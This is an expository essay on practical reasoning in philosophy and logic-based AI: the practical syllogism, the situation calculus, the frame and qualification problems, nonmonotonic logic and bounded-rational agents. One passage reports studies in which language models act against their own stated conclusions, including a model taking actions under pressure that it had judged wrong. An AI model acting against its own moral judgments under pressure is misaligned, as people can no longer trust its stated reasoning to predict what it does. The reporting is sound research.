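Aristotle's examples also have the same defect as premise 16. In another example, a person ought to create something good, a house is good, and so the person makes a house "straightway", whatever it costs and whatever else would be good. Aune also discusses an example from the *Nicomachean Ethics* whose first premise is that everything sweet must be tasted. Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote an influential book on intention, called that premise "insane".

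One objection to the practical syllogism is that people can finish their reasoning and still fail to act. A traveller may conclude that it is time to walk to the car but get no further than the hall because the door is locked. The conclusion would then seem to be something before the walk, such as a decision.

Aristotle says that the action follows as long as nothing compels or prevents the person. This condition covers the case of the locked door, but logical consequence has no such condition, since a theorem follows from its axioms whether or not the door is locked.

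A better defence is that Aristotle was explaining what makes animals move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) describes a theory that covers every animal that can move itself, including insects. In the simplest cases, an animal perceives something pleasant or painful, its body heats up or cools down, and this reaction, which Aristotle identifies with desire, sets off the processes that move the limbs. *Practical Syllogism in Context. De Motu 7 and Zoology* argues that the conditions for acting do not reduce to propositions or logical connections. On this reading, desire has the same role in the animal as the routine that carries out "do" sentences has in the Advice Taker.

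According to Aune, practical reasoning ends in a statement such as "I will walk to the car", which expresses an intention and normally leads to the walk when the time comes. An intention is realised exactly when the matching prediction turns out true, so Aune thinks ordinary logic is enough for reasoning about intentions. He does not count orders as conclusions that someone infers. If Mary decides that ordering Tom to write an essay is the best way to get one from him, she carries out her decision by giving the order.

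This helps with do(y), which has no truth value if it is an order but can be a conclusion like any other if it is a statement of intention. The program still needs a way to turn the intention to walk into actual walking.

### A logic of satisfactoriness

In *Practical Inference* (1966), Anthony Kenny proposed that practical reasoning has a logic of its own. He wanted rules that never lead from a satisfactory plan to an unsatisfactory one, just as the rules of ordinary logic never lead from truths to a falsehood. A plan is satisfactory for a set of goals if carrying it out would achieve all of them.

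Kenny's logic reverses some inferences of ordinary logic. In ordinary logic, "I drive" and "if I drive, I reach the airport" together yield "I reach the airport". In Kenny's logic, the goal of reaching the airport and the same conditional yield the plan of driving. In ordinary logic that inference would be a fallacy, since the traveller might reach the airport some other way, but other ways do not matter to someone looking for a plan. Kenny thus gives a sense in which a plan can follow from a goal without anything like premise 16, which is more or less what Bar-Hillel thought impossible.

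Inferences in this logic are also defeasible, which means that adding a goal can invalidate an inference that was correct without it. Driving is satisfactory if the traveller only wants to reach the airport, but not if they also want a dry cellar, or want to spend as little as possible and a taxi is cheaper. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never invalidates a correct inference.

The logic allows too many plans. If driving to the airport achieves the goal, then setting fire to the house and driving to the airport is also a satisfactory plan. Kenny can reply that people's other goals, such as keeping their houses, defeat the inference, but they do so only if they are among the premises. In *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975) he accepted that nobody can list everything they want fully enough to rule out defeat and still have premises specific enough to yield a plan.

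A person can manage with this, because most people would notice that a plan would burn down the house before they acted on it, but a program considers only the goals on its list. When goals conflict outright, no feasible plan is satisfactory for all of them. Kenny's logic doesn't determine which goal to sacrifice, so the program would still need to compare the outcomes.

### The tortoise and the missing step

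Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is the classic argument that a designer cannot close the gap between a conclusion and an action by adding one more premise.

Carroll's tortoise accepts two premises about the sides of a triangle but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks it to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise grants this and has Achilles write it down as a third premise, but still does not accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise, that if the first three are true the conclusion must be true, and so on without end. To infer anything, one must eventually apply a rule, and writing the rule down as a premise does not apply it.

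The same happens with action. If a program has derived do(walk) and does not move, adding a premise that it must carry out what it derives only gives it another sentence to store, however forcefully the premise is worded.

But this does not explain why the program should do what it concludes. A routine that carried out the opposite of every order would also end the regress. So the tortoise might seem to show only that the last step is arbitrary.

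Rules of inference are in the same position, though, and people don't consider them arbitrary. A machine that derived "not B" from "A" and "if A, then B" would be following a rule just as much as one that derived "B" by modus ponens. But modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood, and a logician can prove this by reasoning about the rule. A designer can similarly judge an action rule by what happens to agents that follow it. An agent that acts on premise 16 gives away houses, while one that compares utilities does not, provided its numbers are right. The designer can therefore justify the step from conclusion to action, but not by adding the justification to the agent's list of premises.

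### Acting on "I ought to"

John Broome treats the step from belief to intention as a matter of rationality. His *Practical Reasoning and Inference* describes reasoning as a mental process and asks what makes some of it correct. *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) sets out his enkratic requirement, named after the Greek word for self-control. It says, roughly, that rationality requires people to intend to do what they believe they ought to do, if they believe that doing it is up to them. Somebody who believes "I ought to close the valve" but does not intend to close it may have no false beliefs and may have made no invalid inference, but is still irrational on Broome's view.

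A familiar objection is that people can be badly wrong about what they ought to do. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but finds he cannot do it. It seems perverse to say that rationality requires him to betray his friend.

Broome's requirement does not have that consequence, because it applies to the combination of belief and intention. Huck can satisfy it by giving up the belief. Rationality in this sense means coherence, and being coherent does not make anyone's moral beliefs true.

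That reply is harder to use for a program, because one that only adds sentences cannot give up a belief. Once it has derived "I ought to sign over the house", it can satisfy the requirement only by signing over the house. A designer who builds in the enkratic requirement must therefore either give the program a way to reconsider or be very sure of the premises from which it derives what it ought to do.

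In their 1969 paper, McCarthy and Hayes used something close to this requirement as a test of rationality. They wanted to know when one can say that a machine has beliefs. They proposed starting with a definition that specifies, for each internal state of the machine and each proposition, whether the machine believes the proposition in that state. One can then ask whether the machine's beliefs are consistent and correct, whether it derives new beliefs from old ones, and whether it comes to believe true things about its surroundings. One can also ask whether it behaves rationally, in the sense that it does something when it believes a sentence asserting that it should. If the answers were all yes, they thought, the definition would be a reasonable notion of belief.

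The questions need to be considered together, because a thermostat would pass the test of rationality perfectly if we defined it as believing that it should turn on the heating exactly when it does so. For a logic-based agent, the natural definition is that it believes the sentences in its memory, and a designer can find out from the code whether it acts on the ones about what it should do. The Advice Taker would mostly pass this test, even though it would give away the house.

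Language models have no such list of sentences to inspect, so researchers compare what they write with what they do. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma2 27B play 64 games of 50 steps each, in which the player learns which button gives the highest reward. The model first calculated which button a standard formula recommended, and got this right 87% of the time. When it did, it still chose the recommended button only 21% of the time, and chose the best button it had already tried 58% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap".

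*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested five models on moral choices. In one in five of the scenarios that passed screening, OLMo-3-7B took an action under pressure that it had separately judged wrong. It did this less often without the pressure. Three of the models showed no detectable gap.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) found that, in poker, three models contradicted their explicitly stated decisions in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. More often, the stated decision was already wrong, sometimes because it did not follow from the model's own numbers and rule.

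## What must the agent know before a proved plan can be trusted?

A program that reliably acts on its conclusions does well only if those conclusions are right. If its rules of inference are sound, that depends on its premises. The Advice Taker's premises went out of date as soon as the traveller moved. McCarthy and Hayes dealt with this in 1969 by making each changeable sentence name the state of the world it describes. With this notation, the situation calculus, a program can prove that a whole plan will work before taking the first step. Such proofs turned out to need a great deal of ordinary knowledge, much of it so obvious that nobody would think to state it.

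### Situations, fluents and results

A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody could describe one in full, so the program gives situations names, such as s0 for the present one, and stores a few facts about each. A fluent is a property whose value can differ from one situation to another. The sentence at(John, Safe1, s0) means that John is at a certain safe in s0. This sentence stays true after he leaves because it describes only s0. The time is also a fluent, and two situations can have the same time if they result from alternative actions.

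The expression result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that results when a person p carries out σ, which may be a single action or a longer strategy, starting in s. McCarthy and Hayes used it to state what a key does (commas between conditions again mean "and"):

- at(p, sf, s), has(p, k, s), fits(k, sf) → open(sf, result(p, opens(sf, k), s))

So if p is at the safe with a key that fits it, the safe will be open after p opens it with the key. Suppose the program also has these premises:

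- has(John, Key1, s0)
- fits(Key1, Safe1)
- at(John, Safe1, s0)

Substituting the names for the variables and applying modus ponens gives open(Safe1, result(John, opens(Safe1, Key1), s0)). This is a complete proof of a one-step plan. If John never tries the key, though, it is harder to say what the sentence is about.

The proof also assumes that a key which fits a safe will always fit it. The designer built in this assumption by giving "Fits" no argument for the situation. If a locksmith replaces the lock, the program cannot represent that the key used to fit.

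Longer strategies need more premises. McCarthy and Hayes considered a strategy for getting John home from his office, in which he walks 17 blocks south, turns right, and keeps walking until the sign reads "Chestnut Street". To prove that this works, a program needs the local geography, the effects of walking a block, and a principle of induction to show that the block count reaches 17. It also needs to know that Chestnut Street is a finite number of blocks away, because otherwise it cannot prove that John will ever stop walking.

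### Plans with impossible steps

These examples start with a plan, but QA3, Green's theorem prover, finds one by proving that some situation satisfies the goal and extracting the actions from the proof. In *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems*, Green proved that the answers QA3 extracts this way always follow from the premises.

A proved plan can follow from the premises and still be impossible to carry out. In lecture slides on knowledge representation, Brachman and Levesque (2005) use the premise that an object is on the floor after the robot drops it. A prover with only this premise can return "drop B" as a plan for getting block B onto the floor, even though the robot isn't holding B. Brachman and Levesque therefore also require the final situation to be *legal*, meaning that each action leading to it was possible when the robot took it. The robot can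 drop B only if it is holding B, so the plan becomes "pick up B, then drop it".

### The telephone that might vanish

McCarthy and Hayes came across a stranger gap when they tried to prove a two-step plan. Suppose John wants to talk to Mary, and plans to look up her number and dial it. The program knows that in s0 John has a telephone and a phone book that lists Mary, and that Mary is at home. It has two premises about actions:

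- If somebody with a phone book looks up a person listed in it, they then know that person's number.
- If somebody with a telephone dials the number of a person who is at home, the two are then in conversation.

The program can prove that John knows the number in s1, the situation after he has looked it up. To prove that dialling will work, it also needs John to have the telephone and Mary to be at home in s1. The premises state these two facts only for s0, the situation before the lookup. They are consistent with the telephone vanishing as John opens the book, so the program cannot prove that dialling will work.

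McCarthy and Hayes repaired the example by adding to the first premise a condition that looking up a number doesn't change where people are or what they have. They called this addition "quite ad hoc", since every other action would need a similar list of things it doesn't change. With n actions and m fluents, a designer might have to write mn such conditions, so a modest program with 20 actions and 50 fluents could need 1,000. Brachman and Levesque double the count, because a fluent that stays true and one that stays false need separate axioms. Nearly all of these axioms are needed, because few actions affect any given fluent. For example, an object keeps its colour when somebody opens a door, turns on a light or elects a new prime minister of Canada, and the program needs a separate axiom for each of these actions.

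This is the frame problem, and it makes more work for both the designer and the prover. Green described a robot that asks for directions at point b. The premise about asking had to state that the robot is still at b afterwards. To use any condition in a later state, the prover must first prove that it holds there. If 50 conditions matter at each step of a ten-step plan, the prover may need 500 small proofs, and it may try many plans before it finds a good one.

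### Listing what can change a fluent

An agent can avoid all this by updating its description of the world outside the logic. According to *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, unsuccessful experience with Green's method led to more restricted systems such as STRIPS, a planner for robots. Moore's *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1980) describes how STRIPS represents an action with lists of preconditions, deletions and additions. For pushing an object from m to n, the preconditions are that the object and the robot are both at m. The action deletes those two facts and adds that both are at n. STRIPS leaves the rest of its description unchanged, so it needs no axioms about what stays the same.

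An agent can also use standard logic to infer what an action leaves unchanged. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* credits Andrew Haas with proposing, in 1987, axioms about which actions can produce a given change. For example, if a robot was holding an object before an action and is not holding it afterwards, the action was putting that object down. Looking up a number is a different action, so a robot that was holding the telephone before looking up a number is still holding it afterwards.

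Raymond Reiter later showed how to combine such axioms with the axioms about what actions do, which yields a single "if and only if" sentence for each fluent, its *successor-state axiom*. If John is the only one who acts, and he can gain or lose things only by picking them up or putting them down, the axiom for "has" is:

- has(x, result(a, s)) ↔ a = pickup(x) or (has(x, s) and a ≠ putdown(x))

That is, John has x after an action exactly if the action was picking x up, or he had x already and the action was not putting it down. Now let a be looking up Mary's number in s0:

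1. Looking up the number is not picking up the telephone, so the first alternative is false.
2. It is not putting down the telephone either, so John has the telephone in s1 if and only if he had it in s0.
3. He had it in s0, so he has it in s1.

The same axiom works for all 20 actions, so the program needs 50 successor-state axioms instead of 1,000 or 2,000 frame axioms. It also needs premises saying that the actions are different from one another, which steps 1 and 2 relied on, and usually one premise per action saying when it is possible.

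*Explanation Closure, Action Closure* points out that Reiter's method is for cases where the known effects cover every way a change can come about. That is a strong assumption outside a laboratory. A similar axiom for Mary's location would let the program prove that Mary is still at home in s1, even though she may have gone out while John was turning the pages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who takes $20 to a shop. They can safely assume that the money will stay in a wallet in their pocket, but not that it will stay on the counter while they look around.

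The axioms must also cover the indirect effects of actions. The encyclopedia gives the example of a suitcase that is open if and only if both of its locks are open. No action opens the suitcase directly, so if the designer lists only the direct effects of each action, the program will prove that the suitcase stays shut. The designer has to include in the suitcase's axiom that opening either lock opens the suitcase if the other lock is already open.

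The axiom is hard to extend. If somebody tells the program that John no longer has a thing after lending it, the axiom above still implies that he does, because lending is not putting down. The theory then contradicts itself as soon as John can lend something he has. To add an action, a designer must rewrite the axiom, which is the kind of intervention McCarthy wanted to avoid.

Successor-state axioms shorten the list of premises more than they shorten the proofs. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) distinguishes the representational frame problem, which these axioms solve, from the inferential frame problem, which they do not. The program still has to carry each fact it needs through the plan one action at a time.

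### A list of exceptions with no end

Even if the telephone stays put and Mary stays at home, the call can still fail. McCarthy and Hayes listed some reasons: the page with Mary's number may be missing, John may be blind, somebody may have inked out the number, the telephone company may have printed it wrongly, Mary may have got her telephone only recently, the telephone system may be out of order, or Mary may suddenly fall ill. A designer could add a condition to the premises to rule out each of these, but anyone can think of more.

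This is known as the qualification problem. Even a complete list of exceptions would not solve it, because the program would have to prove that none of them applied before it could prove that the call would work. People make calls without first checking that the exchange has not burned down, and a program that insisted on checking such things would never make a call.

People seem to assume that the call will work unless they have heard of a problem. Standard logic cannot express this because adding a premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. Nonmonotonic reasoning lets a new premise do so. McCarthy's example in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* is a boat for crossing a river. A designer can list leaks and missing oars, but is unlikely to have thought of a fence down the middle of the river. McCarthy's method, *circumscription*, has the program assume that the only obstacles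 are the ones that follow from its premises. With no known obstacle, it conjectures that the boat can cross. If a premise about the fence is added, the program withdraws the conjecture, and nobody has to rewrite the rule about boats.

Reiter's *default logic* instead uses special rules of inference. A typical rule allows the program to conclude C from A as long as "not C" does not follow from what it accepts. The 1969 paper had already sketched something like this, using the premise that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation. The program could then conclude that John will *probably* be in conversation with Mary, unless it had the information that the telephone system was "kaput".

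The word "unless" makes the rule hard to apply, because the program must establish that its premises do *not* imply that the call will fail. No general method can do this for rich theories. McCarthy and Hayes suggested checking with a particular proof procedure. But a program that gives up after a minute may then assume that the call will work when a two-minute search of its own memory would have shown that the exchange was down.

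Defaults also interact. One attractive answer to the frame problem is to assume by default that every fluent keeps its value unless an action is known to change it. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published an example, now called the Yale shooting problem, in which the simple version of this idea fails. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a turkey named Fred. Shooting with a loaded gun kills Fred, so everyone expects him to die.

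A program that applies the defaults in order of time correctly concludes that the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills Fred. But default logic doesn't require that order. If the program starts with the default that Fred stays alive through the shooting, it concludes that the gun was not loaded when the trigger was pulled, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. Both histories fit the rules, so a cautious program that accepts only what is true in both cannot prove that the plan will kill Fred.

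Later systems fixed this by minimising changes that have no cause, which rules out the gun unloading itself. McCarthy thought Vladimir Lifschitz's solution of this kind worked well here but would need further modification. The encyclopedia lists more than a dozen other test cases, including stolen cars and ferry connections, which suggests how hard it is to get a general rule right.

A plan that rests on defaults has not been proved to work in the original sense, which is a more basic difficulty for an agent. McCarthy acknowledged this, calling nonmonotonic reasoning conjectural. The program should take more care when more is at stake. "Dialling normally leads to a conversation" is good enough for a chat with Mary, but if the cellar is on fire, it would be better to have a second way of calling for help. The default doesn't specify how much harm an error would do. Probabilities would help,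 and McCarthy and Hayes agreed that the formalism would eventually need statements about them, but they objected to attaching a number to every sentence because people don't ordinarily have the information to supply them.

### Knowing which number to dial

So far the plans have failed because of facts about telephones and turkeys. A plan can also be provably correct and still be useless to the person who is supposed to carry it out. Suppose John's safe has a combination lock. McCarthy and Hayes wrote the premise as follows, where csafe(sf) means that sf is a combination safe and opens2 is the action of dialling:

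- csafe(sf), at(p, sf, s) → open(sf, result(p, opens2(sf, combination(sf)), s))

From this the program can prove that John will open the safe if he dials its combination, but the proof is of no use to him if he does not know the combination.

McCarthy and Hayes proposed a further expression, idea-of-combination(p, sf, s), for whatever p takes the combination to be. John can dial his own idea of the combination, since he presumably knows what that idea is. The program can prove that this will open the safe only if it has the premise that his idea matches the actual combination.

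They did not much like this solution, because it needed a separate "idea-of" expression for telephone numbers and would need others for everything else a person can know. A single general "idea-of" expression conflicts with the rule of standard logic that one may replace a term with another that stands for the same thing. If Mary's number is 3217580, the rule turns "John's idea of Mary's number" into "John's idea of 3217580", but John may understand the number 3217580 without knowing that it is Mary's.

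Moore found a worse problem with McCarthy and Hayes's standard, which requires that a person can perform an action and that the action works, but not that the person knows it works. Suppose a safe's combination is 11L-22R-33L. Anyone who knows how to turn a dial can dial that combination, and doing so will open the safe. So by this standard they can all open the safe, even if they have never heard the combination.

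In Moore's account, an agent can achieve a goal by an action if it knows that the action would achieve the goal and knows which action it is. For example, it knows which action "dialling the combination of the safe" is if it knows how to dial combinations in general, what the combination is, and which safe it belongs to. The same principle covers making telephone calls and pushing a block to a place, so a designer need not write a separate knowledge condition for each action.

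Moore used possible worlds to make "knows" precise. John knows a sentence if it is true in every world compatible with what he knows, and he knows *what* the combination is if it is the same number in all those worlds. Suppose he has narrowed it down to 11L-22R-33L and 11L-22R-44L. "Dial the combination" opens the safe in all these worlds, but the movements differ between them, so he does not know which action it is. If the plan is "Dial 11L-22R-33L", he knows which action it is but not that it will open the safe, because in some of the worlds the safe stays shut. Neither plan meets both conditions, but trying the first number and then, if the safe is still shut, the second does, as long as a wrong attempt does no harm.

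This also explains what was wrong with the "or" answers that QA3 sometimes gave. In each world compatible with the robot's knowledge, one of the two plans works, but the robot does not know which.

If John doesn't know the combination but it is written on a piece of paper, he can read it and then dial. To prove that this plan works, the program must reason about what John will know after reading. Moore therefore treated the possible worlds of the theory of knowledge as identical to the situations of the situation calculus. Reading the paper leads from each world compatible with John's knowledge to a new one, and John can then rule out the new worlds in which the paper shows a different number from the one he read.

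Testing a solution with litmus paper works in much the same way, but John has to do more of the reasoning. He infers from the colour of the paper whether the solution is acid. To do that, he must know how the colour depends on the acid and that somebody has just put this paper into this solution. He would learn nothing about the solution from a red strip he found on the table. In STRIPS, a designer could list "knows whether the solution is acid" among the test's additions, but would then have to decide in advance what each test reveals. Moore wanted the program to work that out from general principles. He had not implemented the program, and worked through its deductions by hand.

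The possible-worlds account implies that people know more than they do. Suppose the combination is the smallest prime factor of a very long number that John has written down. Arithmetic does not vary between worlds, so the combination is the same in every world compatible with what he knows. On this account he knows the combination, even though he might need years to calculate it. An agent that relied on the account to plan its own actions could prove that it "knows" what to dial without having the digits. For the agent's own immediate actions, a designer can use a cruder test and reject any plan whose next step the motors cannot carry out as written. That test does not help when the agent plans to find something out first, or depends on what somebody else knows.

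### When the premises contradict each other

Missing premises usually make an agent do too little, but contradictory premises can make it do anything. If a program that carries out every order it derives holds both "John has the telephone in s1" and "John does not have the telephone in s1", standard logic lets it derive do(a) for every action a. The reasoning program, which proves that a strategy will work and then runs it, has the same problem, because it can prove from those two sentences that any strategy achieves any goal. Marking each sentence with its time removes contradictions between old and new observations, but not between two witnesses' reports of the same situation, or between a successor-state axiom and a newly added effect.

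How soon inconsistent premises cause trouble depends on the prover. One that works like QA3 assumes that the goal cannot be reached and looks for a contradiction. If the premises already contain one, the prover may find that instead, which is no evidence that the goal can be reached. QA3 starts with the goal and brings in stored premises as they become relevant, so it may never come across two conflicting sentences about telephones while planning a route. Such errors are therefore rarer, but also harder to predict.

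Green considered having QA3 check each new statement by trying to prove its negation from the statements already stored. If the proof succeeded, QA3 would reject the new statement. This check, which Green had not implemented, would keep the earlier of two conflicting statements even when the earlier one was wrong. If someone had mistakenly told QA3 that the car was at home, it would reject the correct report that the car was at the garage. And if the proof attempt ran out of time, QA3 would store the new statement even if it was inconsistent with the others.

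*Truth maintenance* deals with contradictions after the program derives them. The program records which premises it used to derive each sentence. When it derives a contradiction, it can trace the premises responsible, withdraw one of them, and then withdraw everything that depended on it. McCarthy and Hayes described a similar idea when they wrote that deriving both "probably A" and "probably not A" should start a search for the contradiction. Truth maintenance does nothing about contradictions the program has not yet derived, and its records take up memory and time. The records also do not settle which premise to give up. A designer might prefer recent reports to old ones, or a good thermometer to a cheap one, but either policy will sometimes discard a true premise.

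A paraconsistent logic lets the program keep both sentences, usually by giving up the rule that leads from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". Without that rule, an agent that knows the key is in the drawer or the coat, and that it is not in the drawer, can no longer conclude that it should look in the coat. Resolution, QA3's proof method, is a generalised form of this rule, so Green's way of extracting plans would need a different prover.

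Such a logic also doesn't determine what the agent should do about the matter on which its premises conflict. With two conflicting thermometers in the greenhouse, the agent will no longer flood the floor, but it can still derive both that the vent should open and that it should stay shut. Another approach is to accept only what follows from every largest consistent subset of the premises. This keeps the agent from acting on either reading alone, but it requires a great many consistency checks, and the agent may leave the vent shut while the plants are dying.

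Of these, truth maintenance gives up the least reasoning power. It can withdraw a sentence and everything derived from it, so it fits best with nonmonotonic reasoning, which needs a way to withdraw conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the need for a formal account of truth maintenance influenced one of the first nonmonotonic logics, by McDermott and Jon Doyle. However, withdrawing a sentence does not undo any action the agent has already taken because of it.

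## What happens if the world changes, or time runs out, while the agent reasons?

A proof in the situation calculus is about a named situation, usually s0, the one the agent was in when it started to reason. Finding the proof takes time. If John's program needs an hour to prove that a telephone call will reach Mary, she may have gone out by the time it finishes, even if every line of the proof is correct.

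Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent *calculatively rational* if it eventually returns the choice that was rational when it began to deliberate. A *perfectly* rational agent would act at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given what it had observed so far. Because computing takes time, no such agent exists except in trivial environments. Calculatively rational agents do exist, but they include a chess program that takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to find the right move. The definition requires the agent to be able to compute the best action but, as *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) points out, does not limit how complex the computation may be.

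A program that draws up next month's timetable can run overnight without harm, because nothing it depends on changes in the meantime. The cleaning robot in Wooldridge's *Deductive Reasoning Agents* looks for a proof of Do(a) for each action in turn, and dirt can fall while it searches. Calculative rationality, which means choosing the action that was best when the reasoning began, is good enough only if nothing relevant changes before the proof is finished, so it matters how long proofs take.

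### How long a proof can take

The situation calculus normally uses first-order logic, which uses variables to state that something holds for all objects or for some. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that first-order logic is undecidable: no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it is provable, even without axioms for arithmetic.

This is less damaging to a working agent than it sounds. A program that tries every possible proof in order of length will find a proof if one exists, so it can search forever only when the conclusion does not follow. Many useful theories are also simple enough for a program to decide every question about them. And an agent with a parcel due at noon has to stop searching by noon, whether or not the search would ever have ended.

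Propositional logic is much weaker. It has no variables, only whole sentences joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not", and a program can always decide whether a conclusion follows. The program tries every way of making the basic sentences true or false and checks that the conclusion is true whenever all the premises are. With 10 basic sentences there are 1,024 cases, but with 60 there are more than 10<sup>18</sup>, which would take a computer over 36 years to check at a billion cases a second.

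Cleverer methods usually do far better, but probably not always. A single case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false shows that the conclusion does not follow, and a program can check such a case quickly. Deciding propositional entailment is *co-NP-complete*, which means that its "no" answers can be checked quickly and that it is at least as hard as every other problem with this property. Unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, no method can solve every propositional entailment problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

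This applies to the worst cases, which an agent may never meet. Randomly generated problems are easy when there are few conditions for each basic sentence, because it is easy to satisfy them all, and also when there are many, because contradictions turn up almost at once. The hard problems lie in between, where about half the sets of conditions are satisfiable. A delivery robot's problems are not random, and its designer can measure how long they usually take, but this doesn't guarantee that the next one will be solved in time. An agent with deadlines needs that guarantee, and Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, thought it hard to build useful reasoning algorithms that are certain to finish within an acceptable fixed time.

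A designer can get closer to such a guarantee by restricting what the agent may be told. If the program treats every fact it has not stored as false, it can check whether "A or B" holds by looking up A and, if necessary, B, much as a database would. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues point out in *IndiGolog* that the agent must then start with complete knowledge. It could not, for example, record that the recipient of a parcel is in either the laboratory or the canteen without recording which. One compromise they describe is to let the agent's knowledge be incomplete in general, but to ask it a question only after it has sensed enough to settle the answer.

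### Plan first, then act

Suppose a robot is in a post room at 11:50 with a parcel that must be in the laboratory by noon. The corridor route takes three minutes and goes through the east door, which the robot would reach after two. The courtyard route takes six minutes. The east door is open at 11:50, but at 11:51 somebody locks it for the day, and the building's door system sends the robot a message.

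A robot of the traditional kind proves that a whole plan will work before it moves. If it starts planning at 11:50 and this takes three minutes, it sets off at 11:53 with a proof that the corridor route will work. At 11:55 it finds the door locked. It plans again until 11:58, gets back to the post room at noon and reaches the laboratory at 12:06. It was calculatively rational, because its original plan was the best one for 11:50, but it was still late. It would also have been late if it had read its messages before setting off, because it would have planned again until 11:56 and arrived at 12:02.

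Georgeff and Lansky (1987) explain that planners usually formed an entire course of action before the system acted, to make sure that it would achieve the goal. If an action then failed, the system could return to the planner for a new plan. This method suits tasks in which a wrong first step has serious consequences and the surroundings change little.

### Reasoning in short bursts

In *Towards a unified agent architecture that combines rationality with reactivity*, Kowalski and Sadri (1996) kept the logic but made it interruptible. Their agent repeats a cycle:

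1. Observe and record any input.
2. Work out the immediate consequences of the input for the current goals.
3. Continue reasoning, for a total of n inference steps.
4. Choose an action whose time has come, carry it out, and record whether it succeeded.

The traditional agent's cycle looks similar, except that nothing limits the amount of reasoning between an observation and the next action.

To resume its reasoning where it stopped, the agent must store its unfinished work in a usable form. In Kowalski and Sadri's design, it stores a list of alternatives, each made up of things still to be achieved. The robot starts with "deliver the parcel" and replaces it with "go down the corridor and through the east door, or cross the courtyard". At 11:51 it receives the message that the east door is locked. It also has a constraint that nobody can go through a locked door, so it infers that the first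 alternative is impossible and drops it. Its work on the courtyard route is unaffected. If its reasoning still takes three minutes in total, it leaves at 11:53 and arrives at 11:59.

A failed action has the same effect as a message. If the robot tries to open a door and fails, it records the failure and drops every alternative that required the attempt to succeed.

With a very large n, the agent is back to planning everything in advance, while a small n lets it respond quickly but may lead it to act on a plan it has barely begun to check. After one short burst of reasoning, the robot might start down the corridor before it has worked out whether the corridor leads to the laboratory. It can drive back in a minute or two, but some actions, such as posting the parcel through the wrong letterbox, can't be undone by further reasoning.

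### Looking ahead only where told

IndiGolog, a programming language built on the situation calculus, lets the programmer decide where the agent should look ahead. The programmer writes a sketch of what to do and leaves some choices open. For the parcel, the sketch might be "take the corridor or cross the courtyard, then hand over the parcel". The agent uses its knowledge of actions to make the remaining choices. The fewer choices the sketch leaves open, the less the agent has to search. A sketch that allows any action at any point amounts to ordinary planning.

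By default the agent does not look ahead. It takes any next step the sketch allows, choosing arbitrarily if there are several, so it can end up at a locked door with no way to undo the trip. To prevent this, the programmer puts part of the sketch inside a *search block*. Before taking any step in the block, the agent must find a complete way to carry out the rest of the block. If the block covers only the choice of route, the robot checks that it can reach the laboratory but doesn't work out how to hand over the parcel until it gets there. De Giacomo and colleagues note that when the second part of a program runs to hundreds of pages, postponing the reasoning about it can determine whether the scheme is practical or only theoretical.

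Suppose the robot has only two routes to compare and the search takes 20 seconds. It sets off down the corridor at 11:50:20. It stores the sequence of steps and situations it expects, and carries on without further reasoning as long as events match that sequence. At 11:51 the message arrives, and events no longer match. The robot searches again for 20 seconds, spends 40 seconds driving back to the post room, then takes the courtyard route at 11:52 and arrives at 11:58.

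If the message had come during a search, the IndiGolog interpreter would have abandoned its current piece of reasoning, recorded the event and started again, since reasoning from an outdated history might give a wrong answer. This is safe, but frequent events can prevent a search from finishing. A building that sent a message every ten seconds could keep a robot restarting a 20-second search all morning, even if none of the messages concerned its route. Kowalski and Sadri's agent avoids this particular problem by keeping its partial results.

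A search block can also accept a plan that the robot will not know how to finish, because the simplest version does not check knowledge preconditions. More complex versions find plans with branches for what the robot may learn as it acts, but these plans take longer to compute.

An agent that stores only its starting point and its actions since then must reason even to find out what is true now. *Regression* translates a question about the present, one action at a time, into a question about the initial situation. This is a poor method after a million actions, even for a simple question such as whether a door is open. *Progression* instead updates the description of the world after each action, which the agent can do while it is moving. But the agent then loses its record of the past, and for some theories no first-order description of the updated world exists. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest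 using regression until progression has caught up with the agent's actions.

They do not claim to have settled how far an agent should look ahead. Looking further ahead makes the agent's choices safer, but it also means going longer without observing the world. A robot playing soccer has hardly any time to look ahead, while a robot delivering parcels to several people can benefit from searching for the shortest complete round before setting off.

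### Sticking to an intention

An agent can also save time by not reopening questions it has already answered. The philosopher Michael Bratman observed that a desire to play basketball this afternoon has to compete with other desires, whereas an intention to play normally settles the matter, and when the afternoon comes, one just goes. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, built this into a design for an agent with limited resources, in which a major role of plans is to restrict further reasoning. For example, an agent that intends to deliver the parcel by noon need not consider an invitation to clean the roof at 11:55.

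These designs are called belief-desire-intention agents. *Practical Reasoning Agents*, the next chapter of Wooldridge's textbook, develops the basic loop. The agent observes, revises its beliefs, generates options, filters them against its current intentions, and finds a plan for what it has decided to achieve. It then executes the plan one action at a time, and replans if its new beliefs imply that the plan won't work.

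In practice, the agent often picks its plan from a library that programmers wrote in advance, so it can start at once, but it does not check that the plan can be completed. De Giacomo and colleagues consider this a good approach when programmers can foresee the goals and complications and the agent can undo a bad choice.

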